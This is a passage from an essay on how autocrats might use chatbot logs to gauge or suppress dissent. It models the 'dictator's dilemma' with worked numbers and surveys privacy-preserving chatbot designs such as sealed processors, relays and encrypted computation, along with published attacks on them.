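Surveys give a less consistent picture. Marthews and Tucker cite a November 2013 survey of members of PEN, an American writers' organisation, in which 28% of respondents said they had censored themselves. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, but 89.1% said they had not changed their own behaviour online. Writers who had censored themselves may have been more eager to reply, and Muslims who feared surveillance had good reason not to tell a stranger that they had something to hide.

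### Do chatbot users hold back?

Researchers could run a similar test on chatbots. Users learned that others might read their chats from the order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations in May 2025, the Maine warrant that October and the 2026 reports about contractors. A provider could compare how often people raised sensitive subjects before and after each event, using ordinary subjects as a control. Asking users whether they had become more careful would be less reliable. Tran and colleagues found that people reported much less sexual role-play with chatbots than studies of actual chats had recorded.

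Several smaller studies show how chatbot users respond to a possible reader, though none was designed around those events. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who had shared chatbot accounts and interviewed 36. Because people on the same account could see each other's chats, users censored their prompts and sometimes wrote prompts to make themselves look good. This is good evidence that people can adapt what they tell a chatbot to an audience, but they may not respond the same way to possible government readers, since an official is harder to picture than a colleague who might soon see the chat history.

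People can also become more careful when something draws their attention to privacy. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said using a privacy panel had made them more cautious. One had started "removing or faking" private details in prompts. Faked details could mislead an analyst more than missing ones, because someone who gives a false age and city ends up in the wrong group when the analyst weights the results.

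Knowing about a risk in general may have less effect. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Six recognised that the government might subpoena their chats, but one said, "We haven't really seen a case like that yet." Another described people putting entire medical records into ChatGPT.

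People may keep talking because chatbots are useful and the habit is strong. Many of Tran's respondents discussed sensitive subjects despite doubts about privacy, and people who donated their ChatGPT histories to other researchers had become more expressive over time. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports that people overshared even in a chatbot interview they knew was for research. Some of the 188 participants could edit their transcripts with help from AI. Editing reduced the personal details they disclosed without making their answers less useful. If ordinary users did the same, police would find it harder to identify them, but an analyst could still count their opinions.

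If people learned that the state was reading their chatbot conversations, I would expect explicit political opinions, which are already scarce, to disappear long before questions about health or money. People who need help with an illness or unpaid wages may accept the risk that someone will read their questions. But telling a chatbot that the president is a thief gives them no practical help, so they can easily stop.

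### Four ways of hiding an opinion

People who think the state is reading their conversations can stay silent, write in code, move to another service or pretend to be loyal. Suppose 1,000 chatbot users discuss politics, 400 of them criticise the government, and an analyst classifies all 1,000 correctly. Half of the critics then learn that the state is reading, and everyone else carries on as before.

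| What the 200 critics do | Users who appear to discuss politics | Critics among them |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 40% |
| Stop discussing politics | 800 | 25% |
| Use a code the analyst doesn't know | 800 | 25% |
| Move to another service | 800 | 25% |
| Praise the government instead | 1,000 | 20% |

If critics go silent, an analyst can at least see that fewer people are discussing politics, but she can't tell whether they are frightened or have lost interest. A quiet month after an election might look the same. The conversations would misrepresent opinion less if supporters also went quiet, as some people on both sides did in Kazakhstan.

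Coded language hides critics only until the analyst learns the code. She can then reread the old chats and correct her figures, which she could not do with unrecorded conversations. Codes are also awkward to use with a chatbot, because it can't answer a question about the president if it takes "the landlord" to mean the user's actual landlord.

When people move to another service, the analyst loses all their conversations, even their complaints about rent and hospitals. People who know how to reach a foreign chatbot or run one on their own computers are the most likely to move, and weighting by age or region would not make up for their absence. Few people changed search engines after the Snowden leaks, though. Marthews and Tucker report that DuckDuckGo, which advertises its privacy, still had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013. Tor's user numbers jumped that September,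 but Preibusch attributes this to cybercriminals.

Feigned loyalty distorts the count most per person, because it removes a critic and adds a supporter. It is also hard to detect, since the number of political conversations stays the same and a classifier can correctly label an insincere message as praise. Karpa's experiment could not measure feigned loyalty because it counted refusals, not false answers. The list experiments in China suggest that false support can be common in surveys.

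Chatbot users have less reason than survey respondents to pretend that they support the ruling party. A respondent who refuses to say whether she supports it may look disloyal, but a chatbot does not normally ask, so its users can avoid the subject without anyone noticing. That would change if officials began to check chat histories before granting promotions or passports. Some users might then praise the president while asking for help with a spreadsheet, and analysts would need a source outside the logs, such as a list experiment, to estimate how much of the praise was sincere.

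## Would reading the logs solve the dictator's dilemma?

Even if some critics went quiet and others pretended to be loyal, chat logs might still tell a ruler more than the applause of a frightened crowd. How much he would gain depends on what he would do differently if he knew he was unpopular. Gehlbach and colleagues did not have chatbots in mind when they built their mathematical model of the dictator's dilemma, but it shows what information is worth to a ruler whose opponents are as uncertain as he is.

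### The ruler's gamble

In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both put the probability that he is popular at p. The public then shows either support or discontent. It always shows support for a popular ruler, and it shows support for an unpopular one with probability q. Repression raises q by making more people afraid.

Open discontent leaves no doubt that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises his security forces and survives. Support is harder to interpret. After seeing it, the ruler and the opposition both revise their estimate:

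**belief in popularity = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)**

Suppose p is 0.4 and q is 0.75. Out of 100 rulers, 40 are popular, and all of them see support. Of the 60 unpopular rulers, 45 also see support. Only 40 of the 85 rulers who see support have it, so a ruler who sees support should believe he is popular with probability of about 0.47.

The ruler now has to decide whether to mobilise before anyone has rebelled. Holding power is worth 1 to him. Mobilising guarantees that he keeps it but reduces his payoff to π, which is higher in more repressive regimes because they already have the police on the payroll. The opposition sees whether he has mobilised and then decides whether to challenge him, which costs it k. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised, so if he hasn't mobilised, the opposition challenges him when it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is greater than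 k.

The table covers three invented regimes in which the public has already shown support. In each, p is 0.4 and k is 0.3, so the opposition holds back only if it is at least 70% sure that the ruler is popular.

| Regime | q | π | Belief in popularity | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.77 | He does not mobilise, and nobody challenges him |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.47 | He does not mobilise, and the opposition challenges him |
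| Severe | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.43 | He mobilises, and nobody challenges him |

In the mild regime, people rarely cheer a ruler they dislike, so the opposition believes the cheering and stays at home. With these values of p and k, that holds as long as q is no more than about 0.29. The dictator's dilemma begins above that point. The moderate ruler can mobilise for a payoff of 0.4 or do nothing and survive with a probability of 0.47, so he gambles. Gehlbach and colleagues see Ceauşescu as a ruler who lost such a gamble. The severe ruler has even less reason to trust applause, but his police are cheap to deploy, so he pays for protection that he may not need. (The middle region exists only if the ruler was fairly unlikely to be popular in the first place.)

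### Adding the logs

The following extension, which is not in the paper by Gehlbach and colleagues, keeps their rules but lets the ruler read his citizens' chat logs before he decides whether to mobilise. An unpopular ruler sometimes learns from the logs that he is unpopular, and a popular ruler never gets a false warning. The opposition sees whether the ruler mobilises and knows that he reads the logs, but it does not see what they contain.

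Of the 85 moderate rulers who see support, 40 are popular and 45 are unpopular. With perfect logs, the popular rulers do nothing and get 1 each, while the unpopular ones mobilise and get 0.4 each. The average is 58/85, or about 0.68, compared with 0.47 without logs. If unpopularity shows up in the logs only half the time, half of the unpopular rulers mobilise, the other half fall, and the average is about 0.58.

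| Ruler's payoff after seeing support | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without logs | 1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Logs that catch unpopularity half the time | 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Perfect logs | 1 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Logs don't help the ruler in the mild regime, because he is already safe without mobilising the police. Poor logs don't help him in the severe regime either, because even if they gave no warning, he would be only 60% sure that he was popular and would prefer the certain 0.70 from mobilising. Perfect logs would let him avoid mobilising when he was popular.

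Even with perfect logs, the moderate ruler stays well below 1, because learning that he is unpopular does not make people like him and he still has to pay for the police.

The ruler's average payoff is still 0.68 if he can bluff by not mobilising when he is unpopular. If every unpopular ruler mobilised, the opposition would treat empty streets as proof of popularity and stay at home, so an unpopular ruler could save money by doing nothing. In equilibrium, unpopular rulers mobilise about 62% of the time, and the opposition challenges about 60% of the rulers who have not mobilised. A bluffing ruler then survives 40% of the time, which is exactly as good for him as mobilising and leaves the average payoff unchanged. The logs therefore need not be perfect, because once they detect unpopularity about 62% of the time, further accuracy is worth nothing to a ruler who would act on the bad news only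 that often.

Other assumptions make the logs look more useful than they would be. If the opposition knows that the ruler is reading them, ordinary users probably know too, and some will stop confiding in the chatbot. If their caution cut the detection rate from a half to a quarter, the moderate ruler's payoff would fall from 0.58 to 0.52. Real logs could also give false warnings. Talkative critics can make a popular ruler look unpopular, and he would then mobilise unnecessarily.

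### Why an election can do almost as well

Gehlbach and colleagues argue that the dilemma is largely about what the opposition believes, which a managed election can change but a ruler's private information cannot. In their model, the ruler does best with an election that he always wins if he is popular. If he is unpopular, he rigs it as often as he can while keeping a victory believable. In the moderate regime above, he would win about 38% of the time when unpopular. His overall payoff would be 0.67, almost the same as with perfect logs, but he would fall if he lost.

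If the dictator instead published a figure from the logs, the opposition would have little reason to believe good news from his own ministry. Bad news might be believable but dangerous, because it would show unhappy citizens how many others felt the same. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, notes that autocrats run opinion polls that only officials see, because they want to know what citizens think without letting citizens learn this about each other.

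Better information could also make a regime more repressive. In the journal version of their paper, Gehlbach and colleagues call it a paradox that managed elections can allow more repression even though they involve none themselves. Repression makes a ruler less secure because it makes applause meaningless, and managed elections restore some of that security.

Logs could have the same effect. If the calculation also includes the times when people openly show discontent, the mild regime is worth 0.57 to the ruler and the moderate one 0.46, so a ruler limited to these two would choose the mild one. With perfect logs, the moderate regime is worth 0.64, and he would choose it instead. These numbers come from an invented example and would change with other values, but the reason for the switch is general. A ruler who can read private conversations loses less by frightening people out of speaking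 in public.

### Programs that learn from frightened people

The extension assumes that somebody can get an accurate reading from the logs. The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested a related assumption about social media. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that repression deprives AI of the examples it needs to learn from, because people avoid writing what the government wants to detect. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

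According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored how politically sensitive each one was with a model obtained from an unnamed Chinese social media company. Yang then examined how well AI could learn to censor from such posts. The AI's accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell further during political crises, when people began to say what they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more censored posts hardly improved accuracy, but it rose considerably when Yang added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely.

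This is good evidence that a large amount of guarded speech cannot replace a smaller amount of frank speech. But Yang tested whether a program could recognise what a censor would delete, which is different from estimating how many people are unhappy. A ministry making that estimate can correct its total for the program's known mistakes. The experiment also used public posts, and chat logs might supply the frank examples that Weibo lacks, at least until users realise the government is reading them.

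Programs have also improved greatly since Yang first reported the result in 2023. Today's large language models are trained on a great deal of uncensored writing, which provides part of the remedy. Yang and Roberts (2023) warned in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies could help repressive governments in this way. Law is less convinced by the remedy, because the puns and nicknames that people use on Weibo often don't appear on Western platforms. He says this is why Chinese censors still have people judge the ambiguous cases.

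Censorship can also damage the chat logs. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed Jennifer Pan, a leading scholar of Chinese censorship at Stanford. Pan had asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall, wanting only the ticket prices and opening times, and it deleted the whole conversation when its answer mentioned Mao Zedong. The company may have kept a copy, but a user who loses a conversation this way learns to avoid the subject, so the next log will contain less politics.

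Roberts had a similar problem with DeepSeek, which refused some tasks and got others wrong when she used it to analyse Chinese legal documents. A ministry that used such a model to classify political opinions could get poor results for the same reason. The ministry could use a model without those restrictions instead, but it might then have to explain why to its superiors.

### Ten threats in a million people

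A ruler deciding whether to mobilise needs only an aggregate estimate of his popularity. Finding the people most likely to start a revolt is a much harder task for the police, and Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no advance in AI will make it easy.

A program that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the police act. Raising the threshold lets more real opponents escape, while lowering it catches more harmless people, whose treatment creates new grievances. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

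In their example, a program scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It is right 99% of the time, both about people who are threats and about people who are not. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one in a thousand flagged people will be a real threat.

The table compares this with using an equally accurate program to find everyone who opposes the government, in a population where 40% do.

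| Among a million people | Real threats | Opponents of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 10 | 400,000 |
| Correctly flagged | About 10 | 396,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of flagged people who belong on the list | 0.1% | 98.5% |

Base rates (how common something is) therefore interfere much less with an estimate of public opinion. The program would estimate opposition at 40.2% when the true figure was 40%, but the police would still have to work out which of the 10,000 people were harmless.

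The right-hand column is less comforting for ordinary dissenters, because nearly everyone on that list would belong there. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears a list of this kind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that a powerful AI could name everyone who disagrees with the government on any number of issues, even those who had never said so explicitly. He writes that it could read billions of conversations to "gauge public sentiment, detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out". The base-rate argument does not apply to such a list, since disagreement with a government is usually common.

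Amodei's warning is weaker on how accurately AI could infer such disagreement. Models inferred it fairly well from Reddit posts but poorly from Indian users' ChatGPT histories. Better models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but a woman who has asked a chatbot only about recipes and her knee may have written nothing that shows whether she disagrees.

### Would false alarms stop the police?

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. A program that was right 99.99% of the time would raise about 100 false alarms in their example instead of 10,000. It is unclear whether anyone can build one, because an angry message, like the jokes that East European officials collected, does not show whether its writer will act.

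The police can also narrow the search. Roberts says that China increasingly collects data on people with a history of dissent and tries to stop them before they act. Suppose 50 of 1,000 former protesters are planning another protest. A program that was right 99% of the time would flag about 59 people, and 84% of those flagged would be planning a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect.

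False alarms are also less of a problem if the police respond by reading rather than arresting. Spending fifteen minutes on each of the 10,000 harmless people's chats would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one officer's working year. A country of 100 million people would need about 125 officers, which is not many for a police state, though they would still make mistakes.

Pan doubts that false alarms deter every regime. She argues that Chinese officials tolerate many of them to avoid missing a single real threat, and that they have accepted mass internment as a consequence. She thinks the risk of a backlash depends on how many people are affected. China's zero-Covid lockdowns disrupted life for a large share of the population, and people protested. If surveillance hurts only a small group and most people associate it with less street crime, there may be no backlash.

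Roberts adds that greater accuracy could reduce the backlash and so strengthen surveillance. The calibration dilemma is therefore a problem for a government that looks for opponents in chat logs, but it gives people little protection if that government doesn't mind punishing the innocent.

### The people between the logs and the ruler

Autocrats also get bad information because their own officials distort it. Farrell recalls arguing, in an essay with Abe Newman and Jeremy Wallace, that officials will falsify any figure that affects their careers, and that AI would only process the false figures faster. The three were responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who had suggested that AI might make concentrating information in one place an advantage for autocracies rather than a weakness.

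Chat logs avoid part of this problem. A county chief can report that everyone in his county is content, but he cannot easily change what they typed into a chatbot that a company runs from another city. Roberts argues more generally that a government with AI may need to rely less on human informers and readers, who have interests of their own. If a machine summarises a million complaints about hospitals, local officials have no chance to leave out the ones about hospitals in their area.

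But somebody still has to decide what the model counts as a complaint. Kotte found that small changes in a model's instructions can alter the count, and an analyst whose minister wanted good news could choose the instructions that produced it. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability and to inflate them when their superiors demand vigilance. They also expect companies that sell surveillance software to exaggerate its accuracy. A false number from a computer may be more convincing than one from a county chief because it looks objective.

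The ruler may also come to depend on a few engineers. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an essay he wrote with Bruce Schneier that compares these engineers to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman soldiers who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. The engineers decide which threats the software flags and how it presents them, and a ruler who cannot understand their work may not notice if they change it. During a coup, they could delay the alerts by a few hours.

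Many autocracies would also have to rent the most advanced models from abroad. Gunitsky notes that in June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for all customers until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ministry could avoid the risk of being cut off by using a model it had downloaded, and reading complaints probably doesn't require the best model.

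A ruler might also use AI to watch his officials, but they can resist. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky says it probably worked too well, and that local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) expects autocrats to be more successful at rooting out officials who delay orders, leak or refuse to cooperate.

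Those officials matter because mobilising the police always works in the model, while real police may refuse to shoot. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime that sees opposition may still fail to suppress it, because its enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. If having to pay them more cut the value of mobilising from 0.4 to 0.2, perfect logs would raise the moderate ruler's payoff to only 0.58. Amodei worries that AI could eventually remove this limit too, for instance by controlling armed drones, which would not refuse to fire. That would make the logs more valuable to the ruler and the repression worse.

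Reading the logs would not help much against a coup. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's distinction between two threats to autocrats, revolution from below and coups by insiders. A count of ordinary people's complaints provides information about the first. Generals planning a coup are few and unlikely to reveal their plans to a state-controlled chatbot. An unfavourable count might even encourage them, as security reports on public discontent encouraged the men who removed Bulgaria's leader.

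### What a better-informed ruler would do

In the model, the ruler can respond to bad news only by mobilising. In practice he could also remove the cause of the discontent or buy off some of the discontented.

China did two of these things at once in late 2022. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how protests against the zero-Covid rules spread in November, with some people holding up blank sheets of paper to avoid displaying forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or put pressure on some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests. Economic strain contributed to the decision, so it is hard to say how much the protests mattered. But information about discontent can lead a government to make concessions and still punish the people who demanded them.

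Chat logs might let a government make such concessions earlier, before anyone had to risk a protest. If complaints about missing medicines doubled in one province, the health ministry could send supplies. The government would have to be able to afford the concessions, which Bulgaria's leaders in the 1980s could not. It might also learn from the logs that only a few people had a grievance and that they could not threaten it, and decide to ignore them.

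Buying people off, which political scientists call co-optation, is cheaper when the government knows whom to pay. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* cites research by Xu that found surveillance can make both co-optation and repression more precise and cost-effective. For example, instead of raising every teacher's salary, a ministry could identify an influential union organiser, offer her a better flat, and dismiss her if she refused.

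Some governments already use AI mainly to control people. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) reports that the Chinese Communist Party is using large language models and other AI systems to automate censorship, increase surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Local officials can also turn tools built for other purposes against critics. In 2022, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits. The officials knew what the depositors wanted and used that information to keep them at home.

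Feldstein and Joshi (2026) note in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the cost of running advanced models is falling quickly, which lets poorer governments also use such tools to search personal communications, bank records and location data. But they also credit smartphones and social media with helping young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh force their leaders from office. A government that had read everyone's chats might have noticed the anger early, but it would still have had to decide whether to stop the corruption or arrest the people complaining about it.

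A ruler who chose to respond to complaints would seldom need to know who made them. Officials could restock hospitals knowing only how many people in each district had complained about missing medicines. Nobody would need to know that one of those people was a nurse who had asked whether it was safe to sign her letter.

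## Designs that keep the company from reading chats

The nurse would have less to fear if the provider could not read her chats either. Messaging services such as WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption so that the company carries messages it cannot read. Her phone scrambles a message, and only the recipient's phone has the key. But when she writes to a chatbot, the recipient is a computer that the company runs, and a model cannot answer a question without the text of that question. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that while an ordinary server runs a language model, the prompt and the reply are in its memory as readable text, and whoever controls the machine can look at them.

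Several designs try to get round this, and they differ mainly in whom the user has to trust.

### Deleting, moving or unlinking the chats

The simplest design is to delete chats quickly. The user has to trust the company completely, because it can read every chat as it arrives and only promises not to keep it. A court can also override the promise. In 2025, a judge made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted.

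A model that runs on a user's own phone or laptop doesn't have to send the company anything. The user still has to trust the software, since a dishonest app could copy her prompts, but she can switch off the internet connection while she types. The main drawback is that the model is less capable, because a phone has far less memory and computing power than a data centre. Apple runs small models on its devices and sends harder jobs to its servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* gives complex reasoning as an example of a job that needs the servers.

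Anonymous access lets the provider read the text but hides who wrote it. A separate company, the relay, receives the user's encrypted prompt and passes it on. The relay sees her network address but can't read the prompt, which the provider decrypts without learning the address. Anonymous tokens let her prove that she is a customer without revealing which one. She has to trust the two companies not to compare their records, which they could try to match by time. She also has to keep identifying details out of her prompts, which is hard if, for example, she is the only Latin teacher at a school and wants to ask about her job.

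Anonymous access would do little to hinder a ministry that wanted to estimate overall public opinion. Its analysts could still read every chat the provider had kept and count the opinions, although they could not tell how many came from the same person.

### A question to a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, meant to run code on data that the machine's operator cannot read. The model still works on readable text, but only inside this sealed part. Meta uses this design for Incognito Chat, a private mode for its chatbot, launched on WhatsApp in May 2026. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the underlying system. Suppose the nurse uses Incognito Chat to ask whether she should sign her letter.

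1. Her phone collects an anonymous token from Meta, which shows that she is a genuine WhatsApp user.
2. The phone asks for a connection through a relay run by Fastly, an outside company, which strips out her network address. Meta's gateway checks the token and picks a server without knowing who she is.
3. The sealed environment on that server creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. Its AMD processor then signs a statement containing fingerprints of the software and of the public key. The statement also covers a random number that the phone has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old one.
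4. The phone checks AMD's signature. It also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has entered the software in a log. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts her question so that only the sealed environment can decrypt it. The model answers, and the reply comes back encrypted.
6. When the session ends, the environment keeps neither the messages nor the means to decrypt them.

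If she asks a follow-up question, her phone has to send the earlier conversation again, because the server has no record of it.

AMD's signature shows which software is running, but not whether it is harmless, so Meta also has to register every version in a log. This prevents Meta from quietly giving one user a version that copies her chats. Researchers can inspect the programs, but Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private.

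Some information still gets out. If the model needs recent news, it sends a search query out of the sealed environment in plain text, through Meta to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity and allows at most five queries of 100 characters per prompt, but 100 characters is enough to name a hospital and a missing drug. Users can see the queries and turn web search off. Some features send messages straight to the chosen server after step 4, which may show Meta the user's network address, but not the text.

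Apple has used a similar design, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. In June 2026 it began extending the system to Google's data centres, with chips from Nvidia and Intel. Google has its own version, Private AI Compute. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the messaging app Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer on the same principle. Independent developers can also build such services using OpenPCC, a free framework for private AI (InfoQ, 2025).

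### Audits and attacks

Outside reviews have found flaws in these systems but no general failure. NCC Group, a security firm hired by Google, found that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal users' identities under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once that their traffic is hard to tell apart. NCC Group (2025) also noted that it had reviewed only parts of some components.

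In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) sent more than 40,000 requests to Apple's system and found that Apple's devices follow the published protocol, apart from some deviations in how they use one-time tokens. They also object that outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's programs from source code, which would be the surest way to check what they do. Apple clarified its documentation in response but left the protocol unchanged.

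Attacks on the chips are more serious. Anyone who can forge the signed statement in step 3 can make a phone send its question to an ordinary computer, where it can be read. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged such statements for the first generation of AMD chips that offer this kind of protection. They needed control of the server but no special equipment. An app could block this attack by refusing statements from those chips.

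Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked newer hardware with a device that sits between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They used it to extract a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them run an unprotected chatbot interface that still passed the checks for a sealed Nvidia system. They also extracted secret keys from software running in the sealed environment of AMD's latest chips.

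AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, because AMD does not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position. Both companies leave it to the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the machines. That makes sense against an outside intruder, but it is less reassuring when the operator is the company that the user wants to keep from reading the chats.

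The gateway picks a server without knowing who is asking, so a provider that tampered with its own servers would find it hard to catch a particular person's chats. It could count opinions much more easily, because the same blind assignment would give each server something close to a random sample of the chats in its region. If a service handled ten million conversations a day on 1,000 servers, one compromised server would receive about 10,000 of them.

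Users also have to trust the chip makers. Meta's white paper excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from the threats it defends against. InfoQ quotes an online commenter who worried that a manufacturer holds the keys and might share access if compelled. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so the United States would be best placed to compel them, though there is no public evidence that it has.

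### The cost in speed and features

Sealing the processor no longer slows a chatbot much if the system is well configured. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same Nvidia B200 chips with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its output, while standard software lost 30–40%. A provider that needed 100 unprotected servers would need about 103 protected ones, or 143 to 167 with standard software. The company has an interest in low figures, but it changed only the protection between runs and also published the unflattering results.

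Users lose more in features. Incognito Chat launched with text only, and users cannot return to old conversations. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's model performed worse than the best competitors. This is probably due to Apple's choice of model rather than the privacy design, since Asad and Grunseid found little slowdown even with a very large model.

### Computing on encrypted text

In principle, a server could answer a question without decrypting it. In a toy example, a user wants a server to add 3 and 4 without learning either number, so she adds a secret 1,000 to each and sends 1,003 and 1,004. The server returns 2,007, and she subtracts 2,000 to get 7. Homomorphic encryption does this securely and for more complicated calculations. The user would have to trust the mathematics and her own device, but not the provider or the chip maker.

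Computing on encrypted data is slow because a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, and each takes far longer on encrypted numbers. Trail of Bits judged the method too slow for AI in large data centres in *PCC* (2024). The firm also describes splitting a calculation between several computers so that none of them sees all the data, which works only if their owners do not collude. Programs and chips have improved since 2024, but Apple still chose sealed processors when it expanded its system in 2026.

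### What a warrant would still produce

| Design | Who could still read a chat | What the provider could hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Quick deletion | The provider, as the chat arrives | Account and payment details, and chats it has not yet deleted |
| Model on the user's device | Anyone who can unlock the device | At most a record of the download |
| Anonymous access | The provider, without a name | Any text it has kept, without names |
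| Sealed processor | Anyone who breaks or alters the system | Account details and perhaps times of use |
| Encrypted computation | Nobody without the user's key | Account details, times of use and scrambled text |

The police can still take the user's phone under every design. This matters most when the model runs on the phone, because the phone may then hold years of conversations. Incognito chats disappear when the user leaves the session, so a later search of her phone should find less.

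The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* noted at launch that no court had tested how well the design resists a subpoena. A company can't hand over what it doesn't have, but a judge might order it to start keeping records. The 2025 order against OpenAI exempted customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing, which gives some reason to doubt that an American judge would go that far.

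The best precedent is Google's decision to move location histories onto users' devices. According to EFF, Google can now barely comply with geofence warrants, if it can comply at all, because it no longer holds everyone's location records in one place. Police can still search a suspect's phone, but they must identify the suspect first. Keeping chats only on users' phones would block reverse prompt searches in the same way.

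Google could give up the location histories because its servers did not need them all in one place, but a chatbot's server needs every prompt, at least for a moment. Moving the saved history to the phone therefore protects only old chats, and new ones need a sealed processor or something like it. In Abdalla's account of an expert discussion, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, made the general point that governments can get only what companies keep, and that it matters whether the data can be linked to a user.

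### The safety objection

A design that prevents a ministry from reading chats also prevents staff from reading them to look for dangerous users. Social Media Today called Meta's launch reckless because people might ask how to build a bomb, or get bad health advice, with nobody overseeing the answers. The security expert Alan Woodward told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that people's questions to an AI should remain private, but that people are trusting the AI not to lead them astray. If a chatbot encouraged someone to kill himself and the conversation then vanished, his family could not prove what the chatbot had said.

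Meta builds the safeguards into the private chat itself. Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, says in KSL's *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* that the chatbot steers users towards help if it can, then refuses to answer, and eventually stops responding. This works reasonably well for someone trying to build a bomb, who needs information that the chatbot can withhold. It would have done little about Darren Zhou, whose threats against his former girlfriend reached the police because OpenAI could read his messages.

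Cutting off a suicidal user could also do harm. A sealed chatbot could instead offer to call a relative or a crisis line from her phone, without anyone at the company reading the chat. Preserving evidence of what a chatbot said is harder. WhatsApp lets users record and export what they send to Private Processing and what comes back, but the feature is off by default, and few people would think to turn it on before getting bad advice. Researchers can test a chatbot by asking it dangerous questions, but that cannot establish what it told a particular person.

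How much this loss matters depends on who would otherwise read the chats. Where police jail people for criticising the president, users are probably safer if nobody can report them. In a country with independent courts, the choice is harder, and a company can reasonably offer a private mode alongside an ordinary one that it monitors.

### How a state could respond

A government that disliked these designs could cite cases like Zhou's and order a company to change its software. In Meta's system, phones would reject altered server software until it appeared in Cloudflare's log, where outsiders could see that a new version existed. They might have to wait to examine it, because Meta can withhold programs that contain confidential security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. Ordering a change to the WhatsApp app might work better, since the app checks the server software. In Apple's system, the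 government would have to go to Apple even though Google hosts some of the servers, because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

Autocracies can block private chatbots or require every provider to keep logs. China's rules already require providers to store and report illegal input. A chatbot built like Incognito Chat could refuse such input, but it could not store and report it. Private chatbots are therefore least likely to be legal in autocracies, where people need them most.

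A government that wanted only totals could ask for a smaller change. Private Processing releases some counts from its sealed environment so that engineers can see, for example, how many requests have failed. Meta considers these counts safe because they contain no user data. The system can also run models that classify messages, and Meta has designed it so that the company cannot learn the results. If a government made Meta remove that restriction, the system could identify complaints about the president and release a daily count without releasing the text of any conversation.

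## Designs that measure opinion without exposing individuals

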